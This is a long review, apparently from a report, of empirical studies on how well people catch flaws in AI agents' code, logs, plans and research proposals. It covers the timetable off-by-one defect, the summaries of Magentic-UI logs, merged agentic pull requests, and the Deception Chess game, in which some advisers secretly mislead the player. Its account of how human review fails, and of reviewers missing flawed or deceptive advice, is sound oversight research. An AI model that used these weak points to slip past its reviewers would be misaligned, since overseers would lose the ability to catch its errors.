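Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people handle an agent's finished code, rather than its permission requests along the way. Each participant completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the checks in two, and had a silent defect in two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects.

The defect that participants caught least often was in a function for a timetable of classes. The function had to merge time slots that overlapped in the same room. The agent's mistake amounts to one wrong symbol in the first of these lines:

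```python
if next_start <= current_end:
    current_end = max(current_end, next_end)
```

The first line checks whether the next class starts before or exactly when the current one ends. If it does, the second line extends the current slot to cover both classes. Suppose a yoga class runs from 9 to 10 and a spinning class from 10 to 11. They don't overlap, so the function should keep them apart. But 10 is "less than or equal to" 10, so the code, which should use "<", merges them into one slot from 9 to 11.

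A participant who missed the defect would typically have gone through these steps:

1. The participant reads the task and asks the agent to write the function.
2. The agent writes the code directly into the file.
3. The participant runs the supplied checks, and they all pass. The instructions have explained that the checks cover only basic functionality.
4. The participant runs the example from the task again, or asks the agent to check its own work. Neither step need involve two classes that meet exactly.
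5. The participant hands over the code and rates their confidence that it meets every requirement.

Of the 12 people who received this defect, 11 handed over code that still contained it. The average confidence rating was 4.1 out of 5. The "<=" is easy to miss because it would be right if back-to-back classes counted as overlapping. To see the mistake, the reader has to ask what should happen when one class ends exactly as another begins, and then check the code or test it.

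The participants who missed it hadn't simply rushed. They averaged almost nine minutes on this task, against about six on the billing task, where most people fixed the defect. Across all the tasks, participants spent nearly twice as long on the silent defects they caught as on those they missed. Part of that difference may be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that reading more slowly would have caught the others.

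People reported high confidence whether or not they had caught the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. A manager deciding which approvals to recheck might learn more by asking "what did you check?" than "are you sure?". But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect would tend to raise them.

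Programming skill mattered more than practice with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users.

#### The effect of a visible failure

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. About nine in ten did some checking of their own in both rounds, but they were better at recognising what their results meant in the second. One participant was surprised to fail a task and started to suspect a trap. Practice may also have contributed.

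Seeing a failure may also have made participants more alert, though only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this to mean that one success may be enough to restore people's trust, but they call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases come from only six people.

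The contrast is also doubtful because participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about that rate, not fallen to 9%. The paper's overall figures imply 14 successes after a visible failure, but its two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate is 18%, not 9%. Chance probably explains much of the contrast.

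### Reading an agent's log

Many agents also log their actions and their stated reasons for each step, which a reviewer could use to find mistakes that don't show in the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find mistakes this way and whether a better log helps. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

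In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once, including working out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. The ordinary log was so long and repetitive that several participants found it hard to return to after a break.

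The second study compared three shorter summaries of the log. Participants judged whether a finished answer was correct, and could also say they had too little information.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

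Some of the difference may be due to the questions, which were different for each format. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and this suggests why the flowchart did worst. An agent can visit the right kind of website, take sensible steps and still copy the wrong price, and an overview of the steps won't show the error.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

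That small gain seems to have come entirely from participants rejecting two fewer right answers with the new log. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary log and the new one, so the miss rate stayed at 46%.

However, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new log, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks raised people's confidence.

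People who found an error did so faster with the new log, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the study had so few participants that the confidence interval for this improvement includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have made the choice of log matter less. Several said they wouldn't redo the task in everyday life.

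### Code that goes in unchanged

Public software projects record what happens to an agent's work outside the laboratory. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change to the project. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests from five coding agents by hand. In 288 of them (79%), they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. In 28 the agent revised its work after feedback, in another 28 a reviewer edited the code directly, and the remaining 20 were unclear.

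The share of merged pull requests that went in without visible revision varied widely between agents. It was 165 of 167 for OpenAI's Codex and 11 of 49 for GitHub Copilot. Peralta and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the projects, some of which have stricter checks and regularly ask for changes.

*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) describes similarly quick approvals for changes to build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Developers merged 238 of 387 such changes, mostly as soon as the automated checks passed, and often with no comment beyond "Looks Good To Me".

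The 79% does not measure how often reviewers missed flaws, because nobody recorded which of the 288 changes were flawed, and a sound change needs no revision. The figure also leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected, in some cases because they had caught a flaw. In a sample of 353 rejected pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found clear signs in 126 that the agent's work had failed.

If four of the 288 changes were flawed and reviewers rejected or repaired 12 other flawed changes, the miss rate would be 25%. If 100 of the 288 were flawed and reviewers caught the same 12, the miss rate would be 89%. The share merged without revision could be 79% in both cases.

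People's own changes are often merged without revision too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 made without it. Among those merged, 55% of the Claude Code pull requests and 59% of the others went in unchanged. The 55% is well below Peralta's 79%, probably in part because Watanabe's team counted later revisions whether or not a reviewer had visibly asked for them.

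Records of who reviewed what are just as hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Where there was a review, AI agents had written all of it in 59% of cases. But the projects that use agents most may be ones that review little anyway. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person had taken part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. Some of the human comments on agents' work were only commands, such as telling an agent to fix a formatting error. The records can also miss review, because developers can read and test a change on their own computers before they submit it.

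Later repairs give some information about flaws in merged code. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes within 30 days of a merge, using two human annotators and an AI model to judge whether each later change repaired the earlier one. Of the merged pull requests, 3.7% of agents' and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.6 times as high for agents' work.

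These percentages are probably well below the true share of flawed merges, because they count only flaws that someone noticed and repaired within the month. They also don't show that reviewers were less careful with agents' code. If agents submitted flawed pull requests more often, more of their merged changes would need repair even if reviewers caught the same share of flaws in both kinds of pull request.

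## Judging plans before they are carried out, 2023 to 2026

Someone who approves a plan often cannot test it first or repair it later, as a programmer can with an agent's code. Whether a plan is good depends on what would happen if people followed it, so the reviewer has to predict the results. The reviewer can test the plan before approving it only if a simulation or a small trial can stand in for carrying it out.

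Reviewers can read a plan to check whether the planner understood the request and whether the steps fit together. Whether the steps would work also depends on facts outside the plan, such as how the people or machines carrying it out will behave, so a plan that reads well can still fail.

Few experiments have directly tested how well people judge plans. The best evidence comes from one study of everyday tasks, one study of writing plans with planted flaws, and a pair of studies that followed research proposals through to their results.

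### Plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people recruited online as they worked with an AI agent on six simulated tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written a step-by-step plan, which the agent then carried out. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest could not. Within each half, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, while others could only accept the outcome, making four groups of 60 to 64 people.

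Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that the plan could produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, including versions that participants had edited. They counted a judgement as matching the plan's quality if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. The table gives the range across groups.

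| Task | Original plan's rating | Judgements that matched the plan's quality | Average rating when people could edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–27% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 11–21% | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 4.6–4.7 |

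The 127 participants who couldn't edit distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans on average, and about 13% of the sound ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told flawed plans from sound ones, was therefore about zero. Participants seem to have judged the sound plans well, but someone who trusted every plan would score 100% on those and 0% on the flawed ones.

#### A plan that buys euros but never sells dollars

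In the currency task, the user wants to make two transactions: buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Shortened, the plan reads:

1. Log in to the user's account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy 10,000 euros and confirm the purchase.
   - 2.2 Check the dollar balance, sell 5,000 dollars and confirm the sale.

The plan lists both transactions in the right order and with the right amounts, but the agent turns each main step into exactly one action. Step 2 contains both transactions, so the agent logs in, buys the euros and stops. To fix the plan, the user has to split step 2 into two main steps.

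When people had to use this plan unedited, the agent never completed the task, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it. Of those who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got a correct result.

Real plans also fail because of facts about whoever carries them out, and reviewers may have learned those facts long ago or never. Similar flaws could therefore occur outside the researchers' software, though the result may partly show that people forgot the rule about main steps, which a tutorial had explained.

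More seriously, the ratings don't always match how the plans performed. The credit-card plan was rated 3 because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number. It still worked in 78% of the fully automatic runs, and 79% of the people in that group trusted it. The study counts all of these people as mistaken, which is harsh because they were asked whether the plan could produce a correct outcome. Trust in the currency plan is better evidence of poor judgement, because that plan always failed.

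#### Editing and stepping in

Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly but made all three sound plans worse. In the alarm task, the average share of correct results across the groups fell from about 92% to 78%. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Stepping in while the agent worked helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants couldn't step in, 3% to 6% got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% when they could. More than three quarters of those who could step in still didn't correct the agent's choice, even though it appeared on the screen.

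A reviewer who judged every plan perfectly would still have approved many that led to wrong results. Of the 717 final plans with the top rating of 5, 235 ended in a wrong result because the agent chose the wrong action, filled in the wrong details or could not act at all. Plans rated 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59% of the time, not much less than the 67% for plans rated 5. Plans rated 1 or 2 almost never worked. GPT-3.5 was far weaker than the planners of 2026, which would make fewer mistakes of this kind.

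### How developers review plans

Coding agents now often have a "plan mode", in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before it edits anything. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with such plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without checking. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

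Reviewing the finished code instead of the plan is reasonable when the code is easy to inspect and reverse. It won't work when the plan's effects are permanent or the result is as hard to judge as the plan. Some developers who relied on agents for most of their code focused on the plan instead. One barely reviewed the finished code, having already read the plan. But an agent may not follow its plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents, which found that agents frequently departed from the plans they were given and that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

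The interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but not whether its proposal would work. In one case, an agent proposed connecting to another team's system, but a network restriction made this impossible. The plan didn't mention the restriction, which was recorded deep in the other team's documentation. Another interviewee said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". A reviewer who didn't already know about such a constraint couldn't find the flaw, however carefully they read the plan.

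#### What a 39% rejection rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This suggests that many users read at least part of the plan and have opinions about it. This is more encouraging than the company's experiment, in which people approved dangerous commands almost automatically.

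The 39% rejection rate isn't a detection rate because, as with the merged pull requests, nobody recorded which plans were flawed. If 20 of every 100 plans were flawed, users who rejected 39 without regard to quality would stop about 8 of the flawed ones. Users who recognised every flaw could also reject 39, by stopping all 20 flawed plans and 19 sound ones they disliked for other reasons.

Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, left something out of the request or prefer another design. If each revision counts as a new plan, someone who always asks for one change and then approves the result has a rejection rate of 50%. Users often reject a plan to continue discussing it, whereas a command that deletes a folder gives them little to discuss.

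Approval rates also differ between products. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another coding system in which engineers approved 82% of its plans. The gap between 82% and 61% could come from differences in plan quality, users' habits or what each product counts as approval.

### Helping people examine a plan

A plan may leave out something important, so one approach is to make reviewers question its assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes users think about something before they can continue.

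Participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, each shown with a draft that followed the plan. The researchers had planted a flaw in three of the plans. The plan for analysing product reviews contained a wrong step, the plan for reorganising the minutes of a council meeting lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then answered one or both of the following prompts, or just clicked "Proceed", and rated the plan and draft again.

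- The "assumptions" prompt asked them to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it.
- The "what if" prompt asked them to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.

The assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental workload. Using both prompts may have been no better, or even worse. But participants thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful, so a company that chose between the prompts by asking its users might have picked the less effective one.

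The experiment gives little evidence on whether the prompt also made people reject good plans, because only two of the five plans were sound and one of those was a simple warm-up task about a library notice. Participants could also see the finished draft, which repeated the plan's flaw, whereas reviewers who approve a plan in advance have no draft to check. Still, the result is promising because, unlike a warning that the plan contains a flaw, the prompt doesn't require anyone to know where the flaw is.

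Felder and colleagues built the same idea into a tool called Waypoint. It has the agent list its assumptions and state whether each is based on something it found in the project, an outside source, a test it will run later or nothing. The agent must also state in the plan what it could not inspect. In an experiment, 16 developers each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they spent longer on review, and more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the plan.

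That readiness is hard to interpret because the agents wrote the plans during the sessions, and nobody knew in advance which flaws the plans would contain. In the study of browser agents, a list of requirements linked to evidence made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A label such as "confirmed in the project" could have the same effect when the agent has misread the project.

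### Research proposals and their results

People normally don't carry out rejected plans, but in a pair of studies on research proposals, researchers carried out proposals regardless of reviewers' ratings.

The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, for instance to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy. Each was a detailed proposal with a method and an experiment plan. The team used a language model to give all the proposals the same writing style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had produced which idea. They judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel than the researchers', but perhaps slightly less feasible.

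In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 other researchers to each carry out a randomly chosen proposal on a topic they knew. Of these proposals, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. All scores are out of 10.

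| Average score | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

The effectiveness score is the most useful one here because reviewers first used it to predict whether the method would beat existing ones, then later based it on the results. It fell by 1.9 points for the AI's ideas and hardly changed for the human ones. The 1.8-point difference is nearly as large as the typical spread between individual reviews. All four scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

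After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences were not statistically significant. Experts had expected the AI's ideas to be clearly better, and the studies show that this advantage disappeared when people tried them, but not that the AI's ideas were worse.

#### What the reviewers had overlooked

Before the experiments, reviewers often scored a proposal on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that whether the paper would be good depended entirely on how the experiments went. Reviewers rarely examined the design of the experiments. Once there were results, they noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements.

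Reviewers also gave the AI's proposals credit for planning evaluations that were expensive to carry out. One proposal planned to have native speakers of several languages judge the results, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the AI's proposals and from none of the human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI's scores still fell significantly more than the scores of the human proposals.

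A few flaws could in principle be spotted before anyone ran an experiment. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information it needed.

The way the AI's ideas were selected may also have contributed. The agent generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and used a language model to rank the rest by how promising they looked, while each human researcher submitted only one idea. Choosing the most impressive of many candidates favours ideas that look better than they are, much as preference training can favour errors that raters overlook.

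#### Could the ratings predict anything?

Reviewers' early scores were also poor predictors of which proposals within each group would turn out better. The correlation between predicted and later effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. For the overall scores, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16. A correlation of 1 would mean the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 that they were no help.

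These correlations are very uncertain. With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value between about −0.25 and 0.54. The early scores were also noisy because each idea had only about two reviews at that stage. Averaging more reviews might have predicted the results better. The later scores are also opinions, though informed ones.

The proposals were all in one narrow field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the leading models, and a newer model might propose ideas that hold up better. But the reviewers were experts in the field, so they were better placed to judge the proposals than people would be with a planner that understood the subject better than they did. The study doesn't give a detection rate, since no one sorted the proposals into flawed and sound ones. It is still some of the best evidence on plan approval because it compares people's expectations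 with what happened.

### Deception chess

None of the planners in these studies was trying to mislead anyone. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a small test in which some advisers were. A weak chess player faces a stronger opponent, with help from three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser wants the player to win, and the other two are secretly trying to make the player lose. Choosing a move resembles approving a plan, because its quality depends on what follows from it. Afterwards, a chess program can show which advice was good.

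Zane organised only two games. In the first, the player, Alex, had a chess rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were rated about 1,500 to 1,600. This gap was very large, since a player rated even 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. Alex won, but thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

That liar mostly gave good advice to gain Alex's trust and planned to betray it later, but the computer opponent played so badly that the chance never came. At one point, the liar argued against what seemed the best move by inventing a danger to Alex's queen. The chess program later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have prevented a disaster.

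In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1,900. With time running short, one of the liars recommended capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but Max made the capture, lost the queen on the next move and eventually lost the game. Max understood too little for the advisers to explain more than a move or two ahead, so they had to argue from general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser.

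Two games can't show how often people would choose the right adviser or whether the size of the skill gap decided the results. Max was also confused about how to write down moves and hadn't realised that there were two liars. These problems make it harder to isolate the effect of deception, but people judging a much more capable planner may also be short of time and confused about the basics.

Alex compared the positions that the suggested moves would lead to and avoided risky ones, rather than trying to work out who was lying. This worked even though Alex trusted the wrong person. It depended on seeing a move or two ahead and on making a new decision after every move, which gave Alex a chance to notice when earlier advice had gone wrong. Someone who approves a long plan all at once doesn't get that chance. As in the debate experiments, someone was also always arguing for the right side,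 which people choosing among several AI plans can't count on.

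## How well laboratory results match real work

The two chess players knew they were in a test and had little to lose by following bad advice. Much the same is true of most people in the experiments on AI output. The table lists the main ways the experiments differ from ordinary work and how each difference probably affects the measured detection rate.

| In most experiments | At work | Probable effect on the measured detection rate |
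|---|---|---|
| Flaws are common | Serious flaws are rarer | Too high |
| People know that researchers are watching | Nobody scores most reviews | Too high, perhaps only slightly |
| A miss costs the reviewer little | A miss can harm customers or colleagues | Too low |
| Time is short | Reviewers can take longer, but often don't | Unclear |
| The code or document is new to the reviewer | Reviewers often know the project | Too low |

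These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured all of them for AI output. Evidence from other fields gives some idea of their size.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Mammography allows an unusually direct comparison, because clinics keep records of radiologists' decisions and researchers can show them the same images again later. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had once judged in the clinic, mixed with others none of them had seen. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their results also varied less there. On this evidence, experiments underestimate how well people perform and exaggerate the differences between them.

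Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that Gur's result could be explained by a computer aid that the radiologists had in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh's team gave ten expert readers 200 mammograms each from their own past work and kept the available information as close as possible to what they had in the clinic. This time, scores tended to be higher in the test. When readers had earlier images of the same patient, as in the clinic, their test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Five other experts who read one set twice in the same laboratory agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so the change of setting added little to readers' normal inconsistency.

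The way Soh and colleagues chose the images could explain the higher test scores. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which set the clinical detection rate at about 50%. Real misses were much rarer, and for half of the readers the researchers couldn't find ten missed cancers in nearly five years of clinical work. On a second try, a reader who normally catches most cancers will probably catch more of the previously missed ones than they miss of the others, so the score would rise even if the laboratory made no difference.

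In the hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues, which didn't have this problem, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the later session than in normal work. The low-prevalence effect is one likely reason, and frequent flaws probably inflate detection rates in AI experiments too. For example, half of the answers in the study of agents' logs were wrong, but it's unlikely that half of the changes reviewers check at work have a serious flaw.

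A larger study found almost no difference in average detection between the test and the clinic. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms. The radiologists caught 72% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the set. In the clinic, mostly different radiologists had read the same images and caught 73% to 83%.

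However, individual radiologists' detection rates in the test correlated only weakly with their rates in everyday work (0.15 across all the sets). This is partly due to chance, because the clinical rates were based on an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. The correlation rose to 0.46 for sets with fewer cancers and more subtle ones, which suggests that researchers could learn more about reviewers by planting rare, subtle flaws. But the correlations for single sets ranged from −0.51 to 0.44, so the 0.46 is uncertain.

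Moving a test to the workplace doesn't seem to change the results much. *Radiologist Self-training* compared readings by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and others at their own workplaces, and found no significant overall difference, though both groups knew they were reading a test set.

### Students, freelancers and company developers

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than professional programmers, so many experiments rely on them. Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, tested how much this matters by giving the same task to 40 students, 43 freelancers and 36 company developers. They had to write code to register users for a social network, and some were told to store passwords securely.

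All 20 students without the instruction stored passwords as plain text. According to *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, only two of them attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who had the instruction. Some students said they would have been more careful for a real company, so Naiakshina hired the freelancers through a made-up start-up that had supposedly just lost a developer. The freelancers believed the job was real, and they behaved much like the students.

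The researchers later repeated the task with freelancers who knew it was a study. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that this made no significant difference. That is some reassurance about experiments in which people know they are being studied, but it comes from a single task, and the researchers don't claim that it holds for every study.

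Company developers submitted secure code more often than students and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers. But the security instruction helped all three groups, and a programming framework with built-in secure storage helped both students and company developers (the freelancers didn't try it). Students were therefore good stand-ins for testing whether an instruction or a tool helps, but not for estimating how many professionals would write secure code. Even the company developers' results don't show how they behave at work, because they knew they were in a study.

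Experiments don't always show a gap between students and professionals. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) describes an earlier experiment with active users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which neither professional status nor a background in security was related to how secure people's solutions were. Students who are active on GitHub may be more experienced than most students.

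People who review code respond to instructions in a similar way to these participants, who all wrote code. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021), 44 freelancers each reviewed an insecure piece of password code, and half of them received a prompt about security. The prompt significantly affected whether they considered security. Almost half of all the freelancers still wanted to release the code, although they said they felt responsible for security.

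### Does knowing about a flaw help?

People in an experiment may suspect that researchers have hidden something for them to find, but they can still miss it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review code for managing employees' holidays. One version let attackers inject database commands, and 52 of the 80 people who received it (65%) noticed. The other version let employees buy a negative number of extra days off, so that the company would pay them instead of charging them. Only 14 of 66 people (21%) noticed that.

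The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 80 people who had missed the flaw in their version, 20 found it after this warning. People could skip the second review if they thought they had already found the flaw, so some of the other 60 may not have looked again.

Even a true and explicit warning thus recovered only about a quarter of the misses. A vague suspicion should help less, so it probably doesn't inflate detection rates much in most experiments. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Telling people what to look for can help more, as it did in the 2022 inspection experiment. Researchers who mention security in their instructions may therefore measure much better detection than ordinary reviews achieve.

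### Money, time and familiarity

Many experiments reward people for taking part rather than for being right. In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, each complete and valid response earned five dollars for charity, regardless of how many flaws the participant found. Higher stakes might improve detection, but there is little evidence that they do. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they earned money for correct answers, but they also received feedback, so the effect of the money alone is unclear.

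The password studies provide weaker evidence. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that the lower-paid freelancers showed most clearly a focus on getting the program to work before making it secure. Their pay didn't depend on security, though, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

Reviewers at work don't always have a strong reason to look for flaws, even though missing one can do serious damage. Colleagues notice at once when a review delays a project, while a subtle flaw may surface months later or never. If a company rewards speed, its reviewers may be no more careful than participants in an experiment.

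The effect of time is equally hard to predict. Iannone and colleagues allowed 75 minutes for a questionnaire about four vulnerabilities and eight proposed fixes, which leaves less than ten minutes per fix. Someone with a whole afternoon could check more, but reviewers at work often skim plans and may spend only seconds on each command an agent wants to run.

Familiarity with the work gives real reviewers a clearer advantage. Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their 2022 experiment so that no reviewer would already know it. The only reviewer without special instructions who noticed the logging flaw worked at a bank that sent staff emails warning about this problem. A reviewer who knows a project may likewise remember similar mistakes. This advantage could shrink as agents write more of the code and people have less reason to learn how it works.

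### What experiments leave out

Real reviewers can also affect which flaws reach them. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that earlier research treats oversight mainly as reacting to an AI system's work. The developers they interviewed also did much of their oversight in advance. For instance, a developer can keep an agent away from a payment system, or decide to read the login code closely and skim the rest. In most experiments, though, the researchers choose the task and give participants something to judge.

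Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize the controlled studies for relying on "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". A proxy measure stands in for what researchers want to know. For example, a study might ask whether people trust a plan without observing whether they would stop a bad one. The criticism is fair, but artificial tasks have an important advantage, because researchers know which outputs are flawed and can count the flaws people miss. Interviews can reveal what developers do but can't provide that count.

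The interviewees were also probably not typical. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers expect less experienced users to have more trouble. Even the developers interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Checks before human review can raise reviewers' miss rate even as they reduce the number of flaws that get through. Suppose an agent produces 60 changes with obvious flaws and 40 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 60% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 44 flawed changes and miss 56. If automated tests first stop 50 of the obviously flawed changes, reviewers see the other 50 flawed changes and catch 14. Their miss rate rises from 56% to 72%, although the number of flawed changes that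 get through falls from 56 to 36.

The benefit of the tests mostly disappears if reviewers treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, as some of the interviewees did. If reviewers stopped checking the code altogether, 50 flawed changes would be accepted, nearly as many as without the tests.

### Which findings carry over

Large differences between tasks are among the results most likely to hold at work. In the holiday experiment, people reviewed nearly the same code under the same conditions but found one flaw three times as often as the other. Dissanayake and colleagues saw an even wider gap between the billing task and the timetable task. The laboratory setting was the same for both tasks, so it can't easily explain such differences. The gaps may be larger or smaller at work, but a company should still expect its reviewers to be good at catching some kinds of flaw and poor at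 catching others.

Overconfidence probably carries over to real work as well. It appeared among students using coding assistants, freelancers building web applications and doctors answering patients, so it doesn't depend on one kind of participant or task. This is still an inference, because the experiments measured confidence in set tasks, not everyday reviews.

The detection rates are the least certain. A software company's miss rate for silent defects could be much lower or higher than in the coding-agent experiment, depending on which flaws its agents produce, how rare they are and what else the company does to stop them. The company could measure its own rate by planting a few flaws in its normal reviews, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers, and, before the code went into use, removing any that reviewers missed.

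## What the results predict for planners much stronger than their reviewers

A company can plant flaws in its agents' work to see how often its reviewers miss them. Nobody can yet run that test with a planner more capable than anyone who might review its plans. Researchers disagree about how well reviewers would catch such a planner's flaws, largely because they disagree about whether checking a plan is easier than making one.

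### The case that people can't check such plans

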